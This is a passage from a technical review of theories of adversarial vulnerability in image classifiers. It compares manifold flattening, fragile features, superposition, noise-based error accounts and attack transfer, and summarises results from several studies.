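|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 32.6 points | 0.206 |
| L∞ | 72.1 points | 0.300 |
| Ordinary | 85.6 points | 0.414 |

The movement is relative to the typical distance between clean images, in a three-dimensional map of the activations.

### Straighter paths in robust networks

Films give a more direct measure of flatness. In each hidden layer, the activations for consecutive frames trace a path. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the activations for three frames in a row, the path turns by the angle between x₂ − x₁ and x₃ − x₂. A straight path has an average angle of zero.

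In *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations*, Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2023) found that adversarially trained image classifiers represented films as straighter paths than ordinary ones did. Most of the adversarially trained networks made the paths straighter than they were in pixel space, while the ordinary convolutional classifiers whose layers the researchers traced made them more curved. Among ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10, those that straightened the paths more were also more accurate under APGD-CE, a strong version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Networks trained to withstand blur, bad weather and similar corruptions didn't straighten films in this way.

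Toosi and Issa (2023), in *Brain-like representational straightening of natural movies in robust feedforward neural networks*, obtained straight paths by training with Gaussian noise as well as with attacks. But straightness and robustness do not always occur together. VOneResNet50 straightened movies only in its earliest layers. One noise-trained network had 36.0% accuracy under a weak attack, compared with 52.3% for an ordinary ResNet-50. However, its accuracy was only 3.4 points lower than on clean images, while the ordinary network's was 23.1 points lower.

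These correlations run against the claim that flattening causes fragility. They don't establish that flatness protects a network either, because the angle also depends on sensitivity. Suppose the true path is perfectly straight, with steps of length s, but each frame has its own random disturbance of length n, such as film grain. In many dimensions, the measured angle c is given by

$$\cos c \approx \frac{s^2-n^2}{s^2+2n^2} .$$

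Suppose the underlying path is straight, but random disturbances shift each point along it. If the disturbances (n) are as large as the steps between points (s), the angle between successive steps is 90 degrees. If a network shrinks the disturbances to a tenth of that size, the angle falls to 14 degrees, even though the underlying path hasn't changed. Robust networks suppress small disturbances, so their paths could look straighter without being flatter.

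### Training for straightness

Niu, Savin and Simoncelli (2024), in *Learning predictable and robust neural representations by straightening image sequences*, manipulated flatness directly. They made three-frame sequences from CIFAR-10 photographs by gradually shifting or rescaling each picture and changing its colours. They then trained a ResNet-18, without class labels, to maximise the cosine of the angle between successive steps in its representation. Two other terms in the loss kept the network from giving every image the same output. The comparison network learned to give similar outputs for all frames of a sequence. After training, they froze both networks and trained linear classifiers on their activations.

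The straightened network was more accurate at every attack budget, with no loss of clean accuracy. Niu and colleagues used PGD in L2 norm with 500 steps, enough for the attack to converge. Adding the straightening term to four existing label-free training methods also made each more robust.

This is the best evidence here that making representations flatter doesn't make a network fragile, but it is less clear that flatness produced the gain. The training sequences included frames that were randomly turned grey or had their brightness partly inverted, independently of neighbouring frames. The network could straighten those sequences only by responding less to these changes, so the training may have reduced its sensitivity as well as its curvature. Niu and colleagues didn't hold sensitivity fixed, and the straightened networks also withstood Gaussian noise better.

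### Fewer directions per class

*Manifold Mixup* (Verma, Lamb and colleagues, 2018) uses "flattening" to mean that each class varies in fewer directions, which can happen without any change in curvature. The method mixes the activations of two images in a randomly chosen layer, mixes their labels in the same proportions, and trains the network to predict the mixed label. If two pairs of images with different labels could produce the same mixed activation, the training targets would contradict each other. The network can avoid this by removing variation that points towards other classes. In an idealised case with ten classes and 12 hidden units, each class ends up in at most three dimensions.

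In an MNIST network, the method reduced the largest singular value of a class's activations, which measures their spread along the main direction, from 51.73 to 31.65. It reduced the sum of the other singular values from 78.67 to 40.98, while mixing pixels instead of activations reduced that sum only to 66.89.

The next table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under FGSM.

| Training | Accuracy under FGSM |
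|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.32% |
| Mixing pixels | 71.51% |
| Manifold Mixup | 77.50% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 56.10% |

On these figures, Manifold Mixup beats adversarial training by 21 points. But Verma and colleagues found no significant improvement against PGD attacks, and they caution against treating their result as evidence of full robustness.

FGSM can overestimate a network's robustness because it computes the gradient only once, at the original image. Suppose a network's score for the correct class drops slightly when a pixel gets brighter, but collapses when the pixel gets darker by more than 3/255. FGSM brightens the pixel and fails. PGD has a good chance of finding the collapse because it takes many steps from random starting points. A training method can therefore defeat FGSM by changing the slope at the original image while leaving the decision boundary just as close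 to it.

Flattening explains little of even the FGSM gain, because mixing pixels produced 85% of that gain with no consistent flattening in the MNIST tests.

### Entangling and separating the classes

By contrast, Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, trained networks to mix classes together in the hidden layers while still classifying correctly at the output. They did this by increasing the soft nearest neighbour loss, which is high when classes are mixed. Average test accuracy on MNIST rose from 98.82% to 99.16%.

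Frosst and colleagues attacked the networks with FGSM, a 1,000-step iterative version of it, and adversarial examples made for other networks. Adversarial examples transferred less well between entangled networks, and attacked images were easier to recognise as unusual because they had too few neighbours from the predicted class. They explicitly don't claim that entanglement makes networks robust, and an attacker with access to the network could still find adversarial examples.

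They also measured entanglement in an MNIST network adversarially trained with PGD. The loss was higher than in an ordinary network in both convolutional layers (2.21 against 1.39, and 1.97 against 0.75) but much lower in the fully connected layer (0.46 against 1.75). Robustness therefore seems compatible with tangled classes early in a network. However, they used a fixed temperature of 100, so the loss depends on the scale of each layer's activations. If all the activations in a layer are much less than 10 apart, the loss approaches its value for ten thoroughly mixed classes, about 2.3, however well separated the classes are. Smaller activations may therefore explain the higher loss in the robust network's early layers.

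Ren, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, extended the work of Jiang and colleagues by training each layer to push the classes apart. They chose a target slightly above 1 for the ratio of the average squared distance between images of different classes to that between images of the same class. Their networks had three hidden layers of 1,000 units and learned MNIST or a greyscale version of CIFAR-10. These networks reached about the same clean accuracy as a network trained in the usual way, and kept more of that accuracy under FGSM and Gaussian noise.

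The result favours the argument from margins, but the networks differed in training as well as separation. One learned its layers one at a time, each using a fixed random classifier, while the comparison network learned all its layers together. Both attacks were also weak. The units used tanh, which is nearly flat for large inputs, so the gradients used by FGSM may have been poor. Varying only the target ratio and testing with PGD would better isolate the effect of separation.

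### Varying flatness and sensitivity separately

None of these interventions changes flatness while keeping sensitivity to normal displacements fixed. The arc example does, but it isn't a trained network. Squiggles would be a good place to try this with one, because the program that draws the curves also gives the exact tangent directions at every image.

For a chosen hidden layer, one would measure two quantities:

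- the curvature κ of the paths that the activations follow as the latent code changes, multiplied by the typical distance between activations so that the layer's scale cancels out
- the normal sensitivity S, which is the greatest distance that a tiny normal step of fixed length moves the activation, divided by the same typical distance.

S should use the most sensitive normal direction, not the average one, since random noise is mostly harmless. The program's images contain no film grain, so κ wouldn't pick up the disturbances that make films look curved. Training would then minimise

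$$L + \lambda(\kappa-\kappa_0)^2 + \mu(S-S_0)^2,$$

where L is the usual loss, κ₀ and S₀ are the targets, and λ and μ set how strictly the network must meet them.

Three targets for each quantity give nine combinations, and each combination needs several networks with similar clean accuracy. Attacks should include PGD with many steps and restarts, an attack on the score difference, and one that uses no gradients. Running separate attacks in directions normal to the manifold and in latent space would show which kind of robustness changed.

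Raising S while holding κ fixed should make networks easier to fool. This is true almost by definition if S describes the last layer, because close to an image, the distance to the boundary is roughly the score difference divided by the length of its gradient. The test is more informative if the targets apply to a middle layer and the later layers can compensate. It is less certain whether changing κ at a fixed S has any effect.

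Another set of networks should have a target for κ but none for S. If S rises as the manifold gets flatter, flattening could still cause fragility indirectly, through stretching. If S stays the same or falls, the stretching argument fails for these networks. Some combinations of κ and S may be impossible, because a network can't pull two nearby strands of the manifold far apart without stretching the gap between them. These impossible combinations would show where the shape of the data forces a network to become sensitive.

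## Explanations that do not rest on the manifold

Manifold accounts explain adversarial examples by the shape of the data. The cause could also be what a network learns when trained to predict labels, or how it stores information in its hidden layers. Perhaps no special cause is needed, because a network that misclassifies some images with random noise added must also make mistakes close to the clean images. These explanations differ most clearly on whether an attack on one network should also fool another.

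### Predictive but fragile features

Suppose a camera left a faint checkerboard, 1/255 in strength, on every photograph of a cat, and the negative of that pattern on every photograph of a dog. People wouldn't notice it, but training would reward a network for using it. An attacker could then reverse the pattern by changing each pixel by 2/255.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that ordinary datasets contain many such patterns. They define a feature f as any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of zero. For two classes with labels y = ±1, consider the conditions

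$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0 .$$

A feature is useful if it meets the first condition, and robust if it also meets the second. The checkerboard meets only the first.

Their main experiment tests whether adversarial perturbations contain features of this kind.

1. Train a ResNet-50 on clean images in the usual way.
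2. Choose a target class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule that moves every image to the next class on the list.
3. Use PGD to find a small perturbation that makes the network assign the image to its target class. The L2 limit is 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for Restricted ImageNet, which has nine broad groups of animals.
4. Label the perturbed image with the target class. To a person, almost all the labels now look wrong.
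5. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on clean images with their correct labels.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule is the harder test because a network that learned from the visible content would call every cat a deer and score close to 0% on clean CIFAR-10 images, while guessing would score 10%. The second network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned something from the perturbations that also holds for clean photographs. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with the fixed rule.

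This counts against the view that perturbations are meaningless off-manifold noise. If the adversarial directions came from weights that training never changed, as in the theorem of Melamed and colleagues, the perturbations would reflect the first network's random starting weights and contain no information about cats or deer. A second network could learn to detect them, but clean images have no component in those directions, so it would have to classify clean images by the misleading visible content.

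The result doesn't show that the perturbed images are on the manifold, though. In the checkerboard example, an image of a cat with the dog pattern is off the data manifold, because no camera produces one, but the pattern still carries information about the class.

Shamir and colleagues reply with a geometric explanation, that the second network's boundary ends up in roughly the same place as the first's. In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, they also call the two views complementary and associate off-manifold directions with non-robust features. This association can be only partly right. A feature can help to classify clean images only if clean images differ in it, so a direction in which the data never vary can't be a useful feature. The two ideas fit together best in directions in which the data vary only a little, which Tanay and Griffin, and Haldar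 and colleagues, emphasised.

Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the fragile features. For each training image, they altered a random photograph until an adversarially trained network's last hidden layer responded to both images in the same way, then gave the photograph the training image's label. An ordinary network trained on these altered photographs classified 85.4% of clean test images correctly, and 48.2% under an L2 attack of size 0.25. Under the same attack, accuracy was 4.5% for a network trained on the original training images and 0.8% for one trained on photographs altered using a standard network. All these images have the same number of pixels, so the number of dimensions alone can't explain the difference.

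But the protection is limited. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, a network trained on the altered images had a robust accuracy of 2.0% at 8/255 in L∞ norm, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network. They attribute the gap to fragile features that reappear when an ordinary network learns from the altered images.

### Perturbations that carry no useful features

Some adversarial examples look like flaws of a single network. Preetum Nakkiran designed an attack that fools one network without changing the answers of several similarly trained ones. Crawford and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiment with such perturbations, and clean accuracy fell to 11.3% with random targets and 7.8% with the fixed rule, about the level of guessing. These examples were also unstable. After a random flip, crop, rotation or colour change, 85.7% of them returned to their original class,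 whereas 95.1% of ordinary PGD examples kept the target class.

To find out how common they are, Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of a ResNet-50 from different starting weights. They measured how much each successful attack changed the copies' average output, relative to the typical difference between clean images of the two classes. The table gives the share of successful attacks for which this ratio was below 0.1. Sharpness-aware training is designed to reach weights at which small changes to the weights barely raise the loss.

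| Attack budget (L∞) | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

On these figures, model-specific flaws matter mainly for very small attacks. But the measure may fail to distinguish model-specific attacks from weak ones. At 1/255, an attack may barely cross one network's boundary and fall just short of another's, even if both networks rely on the same feature.

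Sharpness-aware training helps to separate the two kinds of weakness because it made model-specific examples rarer without making the features that the copies share harder to manipulate. The average L2 perturbation needed to manipulate those features stayed at 0.38, whereas adversarial training raised it to 1.61.

Papers also disagree about how useful the fragile features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions their usefulness, and according to *Natural Jammers* (2026), it concludes that they help only networks trained on labels. *Natural Jammers* itself finds unaltered test photographs on which fragile features mislead standard networks while robust networks do better. If so, these features vary among natural images and can't all be strictly off-manifold. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the idea of useful fragile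 features to medical images.

### Superposition

A layer with 20 units can have only 20 mutually perpendicular directions. It can still represent 100 features if their directions are nearly perpendicular and few of the features are active at once. Researchers call this superposition. Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that it may be the main cause of adversarial examples.

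Let feature i have strength aᵢ and direction fᵢ of length 1. Reading feature j from the layer's activation h gives

$$f_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(f_i \cdot f_j).$$

The sum is interference from the other features. It stays small on natural inputs because most of the strengths are zero, and a network can suppress what remains with a negative bias. An attacker can change many features slightly, choosing the sign of each change so that all the terms add together.

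The size of the effect depends on the norm used to limit the change. If 100 features are spread evenly over 20 dimensions, a change of fixed L2 length in the feature strengths can move the reading of one feature √(100/20) ≈ 2.2 times as far as it could if the features were perpendicular. If the limit applies to each strength separately, as in the L∞ norm, the factor can be as high as 21. Errors can also build up over layers, since wrongly activated features feed into the next layer.

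Gorton and Lewis tested this on toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and reconstruct them. Making the features active less often increases superposition. Across 30 networks, more superposition generally meant greater vulnerability, except for a dip where features formed opposite pairs. Adversarial training lowered the number of features stored per unit, and ordinary networks had about twice the average interference of robust ones. In these toy networks, then, superposition and robustness each affect the other.

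The evidence from image networks is less direct, because nobody knows their true features. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders, which describe each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, on ResNet-18 networks with different amounts of adversarial training. The autoencoders had lower reconstruction error on more robust networks for the same number of active entries, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. However, a network with half as many features in half as many dimensions would also be easier to reconstruct, even with the same number of features per dimension.

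They also found that PGD raised the number of active dictionary entries in the last stage from 126 to 351, as one would expect if attacks exploit interference. But the autoencoders learned from natural images, so any activation far from the usual ones might need more entries. The off-manifold account therefore predicts much the same result. A comparison with random noise of equal length would have been useful.

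*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) studied small classifiers on a task where the true class could be recomputed after every change to the input. Each input was a list of numbers giving evidence for several classes, and the correct class was the one with the largest total. Attacks succeeded when the hidden layer had fewer units than classes. When it had one unit per class, all 1,000 attempts at each attack size failed.

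This conflicts with the off-manifold account as a general law. In the basic version of the task, each input number is independently either zero or a value between 0 and 1, so every point in the input cube can occur and no directions are normal to the data manifold. But for real data, Stevinson and colleagues expect attacks on superposed features to leave the manifold, because natural images don't activate features in those combinations.

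They also placed a narrow layer before the output of vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, and used the overlaps between class directions to predict how an attack from one class to another would affect the other eight. The correlation between prediction and measurement was 0.89 when the layer had two units and 0.16 when it had ten. These correlations don't measure how small a successful attack can be, so they can't show how much of the vulnerability comes from superposition. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary.

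### Errors in random noise

Ford and colleagues show that random noise can be mostly harmless even if adversarial directions are not special. If Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 pushes 1% of a CIFAR-10 image's noisy copies across a flat boundary, their formula puts the boundary 2.33 standard deviations from the image, at a distance of 0.23. The number of pixels makes no difference, because only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters.

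The noise vector has a typical length of 0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.54. The nearest error is therefore about 24 times closer than a typical noisy copy, even though the network gets 99% of those copies right. In three dimensions, the same noise would have a typical length of 0.17, and the nearest error would be farther than a typical copy.

Real boundaries aren't flat, so Ford and colleagues compared the prediction with measurements. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. Most of the distances on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were close to the flat-boundary prediction. For example, at a noise level of 0.08, the network labeled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". A flat boundary would put the nearest such error 0.246 away, and an attack found one at 0.189.

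For the noisy copies themselves, the Gaussian version of the theorem behind the spheres bound covers error sets of any shape, not just those with a flat boundary. If a share μ of the copies are errors, with μ below one half, then at least half of all copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The five networks that Ford and colleagues tested were already close to this limit, so moving errors much farther from noisy images would require lowering the error rate in noise.

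On this account, the manifold isn't needed to explain the direction of an adversarial perturbation, which is the one direction that leads straight across the boundary. Ilyas and colleagues object that the account doesn't explain why a network makes mistakes in noise at all. A tilted boundary or a fragile feature could be the reason. The adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues is an exception to the pattern. It became more robust to small perturbations without improving in noise, because its behaviour is far from linear.

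### Attacks that transfer to other networks

An attacker who can't inspect a network can craft adversarial examples against a substitute and hope they transfer to the target. If the dangerous directions came only from random starting weights, each network would have its own, and the examples should transfer poorly.

The fragile-features account predicts that adversarial examples transfer well between networks that learn the same features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the relabelled images made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from those images.

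Superposition predicts that attacks will transfer between networks that arrange their features in the same way. In Stevinson and colleagues' small classifiers, attacks transferred 5% of the time when the inputs were independent, 33% when they occurred in correlated pairs, and 98% when correlations linked all the classes in a ring. The last figure is less surprising than it looks, because these networks are linear, and two linear networks whose arrangements differ only by a rotation compute the same scores. The more interesting finding is that correlations in the data can determine the arrangement.

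Liu, Guo and Gao (2026), in *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds*, use the manifold to explain why some attacks fail to transfer. They argue that different networks' boundaries partly agree near the manifold but diverge away from it, so an attack that drifts off the manifold overfits the substitute, the network used to compute it. Their method passes the perturbed image through an "anchoring" operation before each gradient computation and learns a better starting perturbation using slightly altered copies of the substitute. With a ResNet-50 as the substitute, the average success rate over 16 kinds of attack against 12 other networks rose from 22.52% to 39.28%.

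The default anchoring operation shrinks the image to 90% of its size and enlarges it again. This removes fine detail but doesn't project the image onto the manifold, and the method doesn't project the final image either. The success rate was 15.24% for plain PGD, 20.21% with anchoring alone, 20.04% with the learned start alone, and 28.59% with both.

If closeness to the manifold explained the gains, better models of natural images should help more. A full diffusion model did, raising the combined figure to 32.74%, but a compact diffusion model gave 25.40% and a learned denoiser 21.28%, both worse than resizing. Liu and colleagues don't measure how far their adversarial examples are from the manifold, so the examples may transfer better simply because their perturbations are smoother.

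Some off-manifold directions affect more than one network. Ordinary adversarial perturbations are almost entirely normal to the manifold, and in Crawford and colleagues' experiment, nearly all of them at 8/255 also changed the output of the other copies of the network. Those copies shared an architecture, which makes transfer easier. A more direct test would split each perturbation into tangent and normal parts, scale both to the same length, and compare how often each part changes the output of networks with other architectures.

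### Comparing the predictions

Many of these explanations can be true together. If the classes differ slightly but consistently along a direction, that direction is a fragile feature and also nearly normal to the manifold. If a boundary tilts towards it, the network will misclassify noisy inputs at about the rate that Ford and colleagues' formula gives. Superposition could be how a network stores many such features at once.

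The accounts differ on whether the dangerous directions contain information about the classes. The relabelling experiment suggests that many do, which counts against random starting weights as the only cause. The effect of more data distinguishes the accounts less well, because Stutz and colleagues found that larger training sets hardly reduced the success of ordinary attacks, and both the off-manifold and the fragile-features accounts would predict this.

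| Account | Transfer between networks | Direction of the perturbation | Random noise | More training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-manifold, from random starting weights | Poor | Normal to the manifold | Mostly harmless | Fewer errors on the manifold, little change off it |
| Fragile features | Good if networks learn the same features | Where classes differ slightly; can be nearly normal | Training with it weakens fragile features | Little help while the features remain predictive |
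| Superposition | Good if networks arrange features alike | Unusual combinations of features; usually off-manifold | Mostly harmless, because interference partly cancels | No clear prediction; more units should help |
| Errors in noise | No prediction | Straight across the nearest boundary | The error rate sets the distance to the boundary | Helps only if it reduces errors in noise |
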